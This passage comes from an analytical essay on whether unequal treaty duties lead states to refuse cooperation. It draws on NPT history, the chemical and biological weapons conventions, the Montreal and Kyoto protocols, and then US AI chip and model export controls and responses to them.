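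The exemption probably made Pakistan's problem worse, because India could import fuel for its civil reactors and save its own uranium for weapons. If the group had given Pakistan the same exemption and Pakistan had still blocked the talks, we would know that discrimination was not its main objection. Without that evidence, the case shows that an exemption can give a government a respectable argument for a veto it may have wanted anyway.

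### The price of a permanent treaty

The negotiators of the NPT could not agree to make it permanent. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) recounts that they decided instead that a conference held 25 years after the treaty took effect would extend it, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995 and gave dissatisfied members more leverage than they had ever had.

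The United States wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely and without conditions. *The Hard-Fought Battle for NPT Extension* (Gibbons, 2022) describes the American government's great effort to persuade every other member. By the conference's final week, more than a hundred countries had sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. The treaty required only a majority, so the United States could probably have won a vote.

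But a vote would have divided the membership. The conference avoided one by adopting a package that included principles for disarmament, a stronger review system and a goal of finishing a test ban by 1996. It also passed the separate resolution on the Middle East that Arab states had demanded. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization, judged that perhaps a third of the treaty's members would not have agreed without the accompanying decisions.

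That estimate may be too high or too low, but it helps show what each side contributed. American lobbying produced the majority, and the concessions persuaded dissatisfied countries not to oppose it openly. Their complaints affected the terms and the appearance of unity, but probably not whether the treaty continued.

The extension was immediate and permanent, but the complaining states mostly received promises in return. Once they had agreed, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, and the nuclear powers had less reason to deliver. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never taken effect. The Middle East resolution produced no results for fifteen years. Egypt's ambassador, Hisham Badr, later said that his region had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

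Badr was complaining about a broken promise, not about the inequality of the original terms. Even a government that cared nothing for fairness would hesitate to make another concession to a partner that had not kept its last promise. This may be the most practical way the 1995 bargain made later cooperation harder.

### Review conferences from 2000 to 2026

NPT members usually hold a review conference every five years, and any agreed document needs consensus. Promises to disarm or the Middle East partly determined the outcomes of four of the six conferences since 1995, and wars determined the outcomes of the most recent two.

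| Year | Agreed document? | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Nuclear powers accepted 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | The United States would not reaffirm the 13 steps, among other disputes |
| 2010 | Yes | Members agreed on a 64-point plan and a Middle East conference |
| 2015 | No | The United States rejected a proposal on the Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
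| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over naming Iran |

The 2000 agreement followed negotiations between the nuclear powers and the New Agenda Coalition. Its most important phrase was the nuclear powers' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had rescued the test ban, believed the agreement kept many non-aligned states from leaving the NPT. Egeland takes this seriously, but Butler's evidence was "credible corridor discussion", and delegates had an obvious interest in letting such rumours spread before a negotiation.

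In 2010 Irish diplomats arranged a compromise between the nuclear powers and the Arab League. NPT members agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 American officials announced that it would not take place that year. The Arab League blamed Washington for failing to bring Israel, while American officials said that Arab governments would not talk to Israel directly. Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting the following April. Badr said that Egypt could not be expected to keep the concessions it had made in exchange for the conference.

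Egypt nevertheless stayed in the treaty and kept accepting ordinary inspections. It cooperated less at meetings, where a protest did it little harm, but kept the commitments that mattered most for security. If resentment were about to break the treaty, one might have expected that to happen then.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the fullest account of its failure. The final draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said that the American delegation insisted on keeping that sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that there was no consensus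 and did not put the text forward for adoption.

Iran complained of unequal treatment. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, had joined in attacking a member that had none, yet the draft named only Iran. Iran had another reason to object, since the sentence would have embarrassed it even if the draft had also criticized its attackers. The United States accused Iran of refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*.

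The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran as one of the conference's vice-presidents, over American objections. The nomination seems to give only weak support to Tannenwald's expectation that unfair treatment would make non-nuclear states care less about violations, because the post is largely ceremonial. Many states, including Western ones, also wanted the document to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement.

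Negotiators had already weakened the text elsewhere. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. They also removed expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The weaker text could satisfy both nuclear powers and countries accused of breaking the rules.

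Analysts disagree about the underlying cause. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the last three conferences stalled over a single regional issue and thinks future ones should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts more blame on the five nuclear powers' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful nuclear technology six months after the conference.

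A nuclear power helped cause each of the four failures, so the table does not support explaining them simply as non-nuclear states vetoing progress because they resent their duties. Arab resentment of Israel's position contributed to the 2015 dispute, but the United States blocked the document that year. In 2022, Russia was protecting its conduct in a war. Countries with lighter duties under the treaty have been at least as willing to use the veto as those with heavier ones.

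### Egeland on recognition

Multilateral talks have never directly led anyone to dismantle a nuclear warhead, yet governments have created more and more forums for them. Egeland finds three periods of growth, in 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17, and connects each to a crisis in the legitimacy of the nuclear order. In his view, non-nuclear states kept attending these meetings and asking for new ones as part of "struggles for recognition", because they wanted to be treated as equals and objected to a permanent lower rank.

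A demand for recognition differs from a demand for an equal share of material benefits, because inclusion in negotiations can satisfy it even if nothing else changes. Egeland's best example is the Conference on Disarmament, which admitted 23 new members in 1996. The Conference works by consensus, so every new member made agreement harder. If the applicants had wanted only quick disarmament, they should have hesitated to join. Egeland concludes that they mainly wanted to be included.

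A government might also want a seat because it comes with a veto, which is useful in later bargaining. But recognition helps explain why participants were so enthusiastic about modest concessions. Those Egeland interviewed described the mood after the 2000 agreement as euphoric, although its 13 steps had no timetable and the nuclear powers soon backed away from them.

In Egeland's account, the new forums also made it easier for dissatisfied states to live with the inequality, by giving them somewhere to protest and occasional victories to celebrate. Complaints of unfairness may therefore have helped to keep states in the NPT. Egeland thought the 2017 ban might end this cycle because it rejects the division into two classes altogether, rather than just promising to remove it one day.

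Gibbons's evidence is mostly about why governments signed, while Egeland's is mostly about what they demanded after joining. A government could join because it needed American protection and then spend thirty years campaigning against its inferior status.

### Does resentment block new duties more than membership?

Tannenwald expects states that resent the NPT to remain members but refuse to do more. The cases discussed above give some support to this expectation.

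| Country | Joined the NPT | Additional Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1975 | 2004 |
| Japan | 1976 | 1999 |
| Indonesia | 1979 | 1999 |
| Egypt | 1981 | No |
| Argentina | 1995 | No |
| Brazil | 1998 | No |
| India | No | 2014 (limited version) |
| Pakistan | No | No |

Six of the eight countries joined the treaty, and three of those six have not accepted the protocol. These are well-known disputes and not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. They also depend on the date, since in 1990 Argentina and Brazil had not yet joined and half of the eight would have counted as refusing to join.

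A simpler explanation for the pattern than resentment is that staying out of the NPT has worse consequences than refusing the protocol. A non-member risks losing access to nuclear trade and making its neighbours suspicious, while a member without the protocol can still buy a reactor from Russia. Any objection, including one about commercial secrets, will therefore stop more countries from accepting the protocol than from joining the treaty. Gibbons found that American efforts to promote modern inspections had only mixed success, which suggests that Washington may also have overcome more objections to the treaty than to the protocol.

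To show that resentment was responsible, one would need cases where refusing new duties and leaving the agreement had equally serious consequences, but resentment still had more effect on the new duties. None of these histories allows that comparison. The pattern is clear enough that a negotiator should expect more trouble adding duties to an unequal agreement than keeping members in it, but it is weaker evidence of why that trouble arises.

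Tannenwald goes further, writing that "the evidence is strong" that non-nuclear states withhold cooperation because they see the proposed measures as unfair. The record is less clear for the three kinds of measure she mentions.

Most non-nuclear states have accepted the Additional Protocol on safeguards, and the leading holdouts have their own interests to protect. After North Korea left the treaty, American officials proposed tighter withdrawal rules at the 2010 conference. Gibbons and Herzog say that China and Russia did not champion the idea, apparently to preserve their relations with North Korea. Because both are nuclear-weapon states, their reason cannot be resentment of non-nuclear states' lower status. The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank despite the complaints, though governments such as Argentina's still wanted to enrich their own uranium.

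Her claim is stronger for bargaining than for these refusals. In 1995, 2000 and 2010, dissatisfied states joined a consensus after receiving promises about disarmament or the Middle East. The promises did not lighten these states' own duties, so they must have objected to more than the weight of those duties. But the same episodes give reason to doubt that such promises lead states to accept inspections. Brazil and Egypt helped obtain the "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 and still did not accept the Additional Protocol. They could fairly reply that the nuclear powers had only promised to disarm, and that by 2005 the United States would not even repeat the promise.

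## Treaties with equal and unequal duties compared

The nuclear histories all concern a single unequal treaty. If inequality keeps states out, treaties that give every member the same duties should have fewer holdouts, and holdouts should join when a treaty becomes less unequal.

A rough count of members gives little support to the first prediction. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member. In August 2025 it had 193 members and four states outside it (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan), according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) from the OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention. The NPT has five states outside it, counting North Korea, and three of those are also outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every UN member belongs to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which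 openly gives rich countries heavier duties than poor ones.

Four agreements show more about why states refuse.

| Agreement | Duties | Who objected | Main reasons given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Equal | Egypt | Israel is outside the NPT | Egypt still outside |
| Biological Weapons Convention, draft inspection protocol, 2001 | Equal | United States | Inspections would not work and would expose secrets | No protocol |
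| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Heavier for rich countries | China and India | They needed money and technology to comply | Joined in 1991 and 1992 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Emission limits for industrialized countries only | United States | Developing countries were exempt, and the cost was too high | Never ratified |

### Egypt and the chemical weapons ban

Egypt helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention but declined to sign it. The equal wording did not satisfy Egypt because it compared itself with Israel across all weapons of mass destruction, and Israel has nuclear weapons. The Trench's *Regional security and the Chemical Weapons Convention* traces this position to 1990, when President Hosni Mubarak proposed that every state in the Middle East give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. In September 1992 the Arab League made its members' support for the convention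 depend on Israel's response to calls to join the NPT. Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, told the United Nations that the League wanted "equal obligations applicable by one standard" to every state in the region.

Egypt has kept to this. Its delegate said in October 2001 that it would not sign until Israel joined the NPT, according to the UN General Assembly's *Official Records* (2001). The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt refusing to sign WMD treaties* reported that by 2009 Egypt would join the chemical and biological conventions only if Israel joined both of them and the NPT. Egypt signed the biological convention in 1972 but has never ratified it.

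This refusal shows that equal wording cannot settle a complaint about a different inequality that the treaty's drafters had no power to remove, but it does not disprove the fairness account.

The other Arab governments had endorsed the same complaint. The Independent reported in January 1993 that some of the League's 22 members would stay away from the signing ceremony because of Israel's arsenal. Nine Arab states had nevertheless joined by the end of 1997, and today Egypt is the only League member outside the convention. Israel did not join the NPT in that time, so the inequality they had protested against had not diminished.

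Mills (2002), in *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism*, explains why the Gulf states and Jordan changed their minds about joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Gulf states cared about their oil and chemical industries, and the convention restricts trade with non-members. From April 2000, for example, members could no longer trade with non-members in Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses but can also serve as ingredients for weapons. Jordan, which has several dangerous neighbours and no chemical weapons, valued the convention's promise of help to any member attacked with such weapons. Iraq, Libya and Syria, which did have chemical weapons, joined later under international pressure.

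The same incentives had less effect on Egypt. Its chemical industry sells mostly to the home market, so Mills expected trade restrictions to do it little harm. She also reports a view among regional observers that Egypt wanted to keep a chemical option to counter Israel's nuclear weapons. That would be a security motive, but it arises from the same gap that Egypt calls unfair. Egypt may also have been bargaining, because The Trench describes the Arab position partly as a way to get other governments to press Israel. Whether Egypt's motive was fairness, security or bargaining, we would expect it to sign if Israel gave up its nuclear weapons, so even that would not show which motive had kept it out.

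Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. At the 2001 meeting, its delegate complained that other countries in the region had said they would stay out even if Israel ratified. According to The Trench, the Arab position probably made Israel more reluctant. If so, Egypt's protest against one inequality helped create an assurance problem in a treaty with equal terms.

India's behaviour fits the fairness account better. It has always refused to join the NPT, but it joined the chemical weapons ban, and Dawn's *N Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban* lists it among the countries that declared a stockpile. Members must destroy such stockpiles, so India accepted an equal duty that required it to give up weapons it already had. However, China and Pakistan also joined the chemical weapons ban, whereas neither has joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. Chemical weapons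 were also much less important to India's defence than nuclear ones.

### The inspection protocol that the United States rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, also imposes the same ban on every member, but it has no system of inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union joined and secretly went on making biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes.

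His speech, which USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) printed in full, gave two kinds of reason. One was that inspections would not work. Chemical weapons require ingredients that a limited number of recognizable plants produce, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. Under the draft, countries would in effect declare a nearly random sample of these, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

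The other reason was that the burdens would be unequal. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons, because those countries had the most biological facilities. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so Mahley argued that it had the most secrets at risk. Its companies could also lose commercial information to competitors. Although the rules were the same for everyone, he thought they would expose the United States more than other countries and do little to stop cheating.

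The first reason probably carried more weight. The United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepted inspections of its chemical industry, which also has commercial secrets. Mahley's account of why inspections work for chemical weapons but not for biological ones would explain why the country then refused biological inspections. He also said that American negotiators had raised these concerns from 1995, so this was not only the new president's view. But the evidence is not conclusive, because a government may judge a measure's effectiveness more harshly when it expects to bear most of the burden.

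Other delegations also had complaints. One wanted to delete the protections for commercial information, arguing that only a few advanced countries needed them. Another demand was that members abolish their separate export controls once the protocol took effect. Mahley objected that some countries treated trade and development benefits as the "prices" of accepting security measures, although many of them faced a greater biological threat than the United States.

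Relaxing export controls as compensation might have won over countries that felt shut out of biotechnology, but it would also have made materials and equipment for weapons easier to obtain. The United States considered this too great a risk to accept in return for inspections it did not trust.

The United States remained bound by the convention itself. Mahley pointed out that rejecting the protocol released none of the convention's 143 members from the ban (USINFO, 2001). The United States had therefore refused a further duty, much as Brazil refused the Additional Protocol, though the United States was the convention's most technologically advanced member.

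### Paying China and India to protect the ozone layer

Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Article 5 allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to delay each cut by ten years. China and India both qualified, but neither joined. They expected refrigerator use to grow quickly, and the substitutes for CFCs were expensive and mostly controlled by Western companies. Rich countries had also caused most of the damage.

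In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by industrialized countries, to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without CFCs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The grace period already existed while China and India were refusing to join, so a lighter duty had not been enough to bring them in. The London meeting then replaced the treaty's 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, and China and India accepted this heavier duty once others were paying for it.

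The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success for compensation among the four agreements, but it does not show that a sense of unfairness had kept China and India out. Self-interested governments holding out for money would have behaved the same way, as in the earlier transfer example. The protocol also threatened non-members with trade restrictions, first on CFCs and then on products containing them, so China and India risked losing export markets by staying out.

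The design of the fund made the promise of payment more believable. Since 1990 the Montreal Protocol has acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help has not arrived can notify the others, who may not start proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do. If a vote on the fund is necessary, it needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the rich countries voting and most of the developing ones. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader stops paying a laggard that can no longer compete. But under the Montreal Protocol, recipient countries could respond to missing payments by slowing their phase-out. The Arab states, by contrast, gave up their leverage at the 1995 NPT conference as soon as they agreed to make the treaty permanent.

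Rich countries could also share the technology for making refrigerators without CFCs at little risk to the treaty, because using it does not damage the ozone layer. Relaxing export controls on biological equipment would have been riskier.

Rich countries accepted heavier duties and then agreed to pay for other countries' compliance. The US Senate approved the original protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, even though it let developing countries delay compliance by ten years. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoiding skin cancer, would far exceed the costs.

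### Kyoto and the party with the heavier duty

Nine years later, on 25 July 1997, the Senate objected to unequal duties in a future climate treaty, passing Senate Resolution 98 by 95 votes to 0. The Kyoto conference, which produced the treaty, ended more than four months later. In the resolution, the Senate advised the president not to sign any agreement that set new emission limits for industrialized countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The Senate did not require the limits to be the same for both groups.

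The Kyoto Protocol did not meet this condition. It required the United States to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7% below their 1990 level, while China, India and other developing countries had no limits. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to several senators that he opposed it because it exempted 80% of the world and would seriously harm the American economy.

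Here the complaint came from the leader, the party with the heavier duty. The Senate stated its objection before the negotiations finished, so it was not an excuse invented after refusing. But the resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, whether or not it bound developing countries. Its preamble attributed the expected harm to both the "disparity of treatment" and the size of the required cuts. Senators could vote for it because they resented China's exemption or simply because they thought the cuts too expensive, and the unanimous vote does not show how many had each reason.

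Other governments accepted the same inequality. The European Union and Japan ratified in 2002 and took on limits that China did not have. Australia refused for years, partly because developing countries were exempt, but ratified in December 2007 after an election brought in a new government, even though the exemption hadn't changed.

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol despite its unequal duties, which also suggests that such duties alone don't lead it to reject a treaty. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to make the same cuts as developed countries, but later, whereas the Kyoto Protocol set no date for them to start. Phasing out CFCs was also cheap compared with cutting fossil fuel use. Similarly, the climate opinion surveys discussed earlier found that cost reduced support much more than an unequal division of costs did.

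The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed the exemption and requires every member to submit a plan for its own emissions. The United States joined in 2016 and rejoined in 2021 under Democratic presidents, and left in 2020 and January 2026 under President Trump. In 2017 Trump still called the agreement unfair, pointing out that China could go on increasing its emissions for years. The formal duty was now much more equal, but countries chose their own targets, so an American president could still compare those targets and object.

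### How far four cases can go

The four agreements show that unequal duties do not always cause refusal and that equal duties do not always prevent it. The Montreal Protocol has universal membership despite its unequal duties, and Egypt and the United States turned down equal ones. We cannot estimate from these cases how often inequality determines whether a state refuses. They are well-known disputes, chosen because someone refused, and the agreements also differ in how burdensome they are, how easy it is to detect cheating and what a member would lose if others cheated.

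Comparisons within each treaty are more informative because they hold some of this constant. Arab governments joined the chemical weapons ban even though the inequality they had protested remained. Australia did the same with Kyoto. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its terms improved, but the improvement included money. No government in these comparisons refused an unequal duty and then accepted it only because others took on more.

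### Would disarmament win support for nonproliferation?

Nuclear disarmament comes closer to that test. When the United States and Russia dismantle warheads, they give up more while the duties of non-nuclear states stay the same. If those states cooperate less because the sacrifices are unequal, disarmament should make them more willing to support inspections, export controls and pressure on countries that break the rules. Specialists call this the linkage hypothesis.

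Both sides had asserted their answers for decades as if they were obvious, according to Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, tried to collect every argument for and against linkage, and sorted them by the kind of cause involved:

- Security: a state may want the bomb because a nuclear power threatens it.
- Institutions and bargaining: non-nuclear states may treat new duties as their side of a deal and withhold them until the nuclear powers deliver theirs.
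- Norms: a rule against nuclear weapons may lose authority if powerful countries plan to keep theirs forever.
- Domestic politics: officials who favour inspections may find them easier to defend at home if the nuclear powers are disarming.
- Psychology: people who feel unfairly treated may react emotionally and refuse even when cooperation would benefit them.

Some of these causes would work directly, by making a state want its own nuclear weapons. Others would work indirectly, by making states that do not want the bomb less willing to help stop those that do. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a 2013 International Security summary for policymakers, Knopf judges that the strongest reason to expect linkage is an indirect one that combines norms with psychology. He reasons, much as Tannenwald does, that non-nuclear states resent being asked for more while the nuclear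 powers keep their arsenals.

Many advocates of disarmament claim only that it has an indirect effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes David Shorr, who knew of nobody who expected arms cuts to change the minds of Iranian or North Korean leaders. He thought the cuts would help the United States win other countries' support for pressuring Iran and North Korea.

The main objection is that the United States and Russia have already made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals, and proliferation continued. By official count, the American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 5,113 in 2009. *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman 2021) quotes Senator Jon Kyl's 2010 argument that the reductions "had no discernible effect on nuclear proliferation". During those years, Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes, and India and Pakistan tested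 weapons. Ford had earlier concluded, similarly, that the cuts did not bring cooperation in return.

Scheinman finds the record inconclusive. In the 1990s, nuclear arsenals shrank, and states also extended the NPT permanently, agreed on the Additional Protocol and tightened the rules for nuclear suppliers. This timing fits the linkage hypothesis, but the end of the Cold War could explain both the smaller arsenals and the cooperation.

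Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the objection statistically using data on the size of the US arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to whether other states sought nuclear weapons, gave sensitive nuclear help to others, or how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. This is good evidence against a direct link between arsenal size and the spread of nuclear weapons. It is less useful for judging Tannenwald's claim, because only the Security Council votes measure support for action against others, and few states sit on the Council at once. The outcomes Kroenig lists do not include accepting the Additional Protocol or giving up enrichment.

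Knopf replies that warhead numbers are the wrong measure. Non-nuclear states care more about whether the nuclear powers intend to give up their weapons eventually, and a country can scrap thousands of old warheads while planning to keep the rest for good. He suggests looking instead at the 13 disarmament steps agreed in 2000, especially whether the US Senate ratifies the nuclear test ban treaty, which it has never done.

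The reply is reasonable, since the governments concerned say they want signs of intent. It also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because supporters can always say a signal was too weak. Past promises provide a partial test of the hypothesis. Brazil and Egypt still refused wider inspections after the nuclear powers' 2000 undertaking, and again after President Obama promised in 2009 to seek a world without nuclear weapons.

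Knopf also argues, less convincingly, that some linkage probably exists because the case against it does not apply to every state. For example, a state that worries only about a non-nuclear neighbour will ignore American disarmament, but one with a nuclear-armed rival might not. This shows that linkage is possible, but not that it has changed any government's policy.

Knopf expects signs of commitment to disarmament to increase support for nonproliferation on balance, but only modestly, because many other things influence governments. He also considers the risk that disarmament might alarm American allies and lead some of them to build their own weapons. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, 31 countries were under American nuclear protection. Knopf has studied such guarantees and found that allies judge them mostly by their relationship with Washington and pay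 little attention to the size of the American arsenal.

Scheinman thinks disarmament and support for stronger rules are linked in one way: non-nuclear states withhold their support as leverage to get disarmament commitments. If so, it is not surprising that the nuclear cuts after the Cold War won little in return, because Washington and Moscow made them largely for their own reasons and did not require non-nuclear states to accept new duties. The ozone fund, by contrast, offered China and India money only if they joined.

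## How governments have responded to unequal AI restrictions

American controls on AI chips and models rank countries as openly as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but they don't require other countries' agreement. Washington decides what American companies may sell, and foreign governments can't veto its decisions or opt out of them. They can still refuse to discuss dangerous models, adopt their own export controls or help catch chip smugglers, all of which Washington wants. They can also turn to another supplier. Complaints about unequal treatment could therefore lead governments to stop cooperating, cooperate on different terms or work with other countries instead.

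### Chip controls and the three-tier rule

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. China objected, but in May 2024 it sent officials to Geneva for talks with the United States on AI risks, where they objected again. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). China took both steps despite its objections, though neither required it to give up anything it wanted.

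In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls worldwide. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and chip-industry partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Unlimited |
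| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | A cap for each country, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

Through 2027, the rule capped each second-tier country at the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. Because the cap was based on computing power, it would have allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Approved companies could go well beyond the cap if they met strict security conditions and cut their ties to Chinese suppliers. According to CSIS, the aim was to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the leaders.

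CSIS predicted that Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, would feel bitterly slighted. It argued that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it would never have won. A country that did not plan to buy 50,000 chips would have lost little under the cap, so any anger there would have been mostly about status.

Malaysia had more at stake because its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 of those megawatts, which helps explain why American officials worried about chips in third countries. The rule would have eased restrictions on some other second-tier countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed an American licence for every purchase of advanced chips, and the rule would have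 let them import limited numbers without one.

Comparing these three groups would have been a good test of whether governments react to their rank or to the cost. But in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to the second tier. Foreign resentment was therefore part of the official explanation, but American companies had also campaigned against the rule and probably had more influence over the decision.

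Access remained unequal after the withdrawal. That week, Trump toured the Gulf and announced large data-centre projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that would use American chips. Second-tier countries no longer faced a published ranking and could bargain individually, which favours those with plenty of money and electricity to offer.

### The order of June 2026

The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. CSIS thought this would push second-tier countries towards open-weight models and make China their main supplier. The rule never took full effect, but the US government restricted access to two American models in June 2026, and critics say the predicted shift followed.

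Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) give the critics' account in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order also shut out many of the industry's own engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born (though some of them will have become citizens). By 1 July the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5.

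The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Z.ai advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the American order.

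They may be right about the publicity, but training and testing a large model takes time, so Z.ai and Rio must have built their models, GLM-5.2 in Z.ai's case, before they knew of the order. The order may have influenced when they released the models and how they advertised them, but it could not have caused the decision to develop them.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite customers' growing use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of this growth must have come before the order, which was less than three weeks old when they wrote. Two of their other examples, Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think, already used Qwen in 2025.

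Price is a simpler explanation for much of the growth. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (word fragments) for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Customers can also adapt an open-weight model to a local language and keep their data on their own machines.

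Anthropic's decision to withdraw the models for everyone allows a better test. American and foreign customers lost the same models at the same moment, but the order had targeted only foreign customers. If foreign customers then moved to Chinese models faster than similar American ones, unequal treatment would be a likely reason. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't make this comparison.

A clear difference between the two groups would not necessarily show resentment. A foreign bank might avoid a supplier that Washington can shut off overnight, even if the bank had no view on whether the order was fair. To win the bank back, the United States would have to credibly promise continued access, and an apology or a more polite explanation would do little. Palantir, an American defence contractor, made much the same commercial point when it advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to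 "control their fate".

Graylin and Rosenwasser name no government that left a security arrangement because of the order, which was meant to contain hacking abilities. If the order weakened security, it more likely did so by leading customers to switch from Anthropic's servers to downloaded models, which put them beyond the developer's control.

### China's complaint and its own restrictions

China has objected to American controls more often than any other country has, and its objections intensified in late 2026. On 1 December its commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and called new limits on renting computing power abroad an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News (*China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron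 curtain' through export curbs*).

Chinese officials also reject American allegations that Chinese labs have distilled American models. The dispute is partly about what the labs did, but a ban on distillation would also be another rule that burdens the leader less even when it applies to everyone, because the leader has much less to gain from copying.

China's commerce ministry asks for relations based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on this phrase at their summits that year. Trump also complained that trade with China was "very lopsided" when the two met in November. The US can endorse fairness with trade in mind, and China with technology in mind, so their agreement on the phrase is little guide to what either would accept.

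China's government also has material reasons to complain, and would protest even if it cared only about computing power. According to Gulf News, the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese labs would have to rely more on domestic chips, and Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design.

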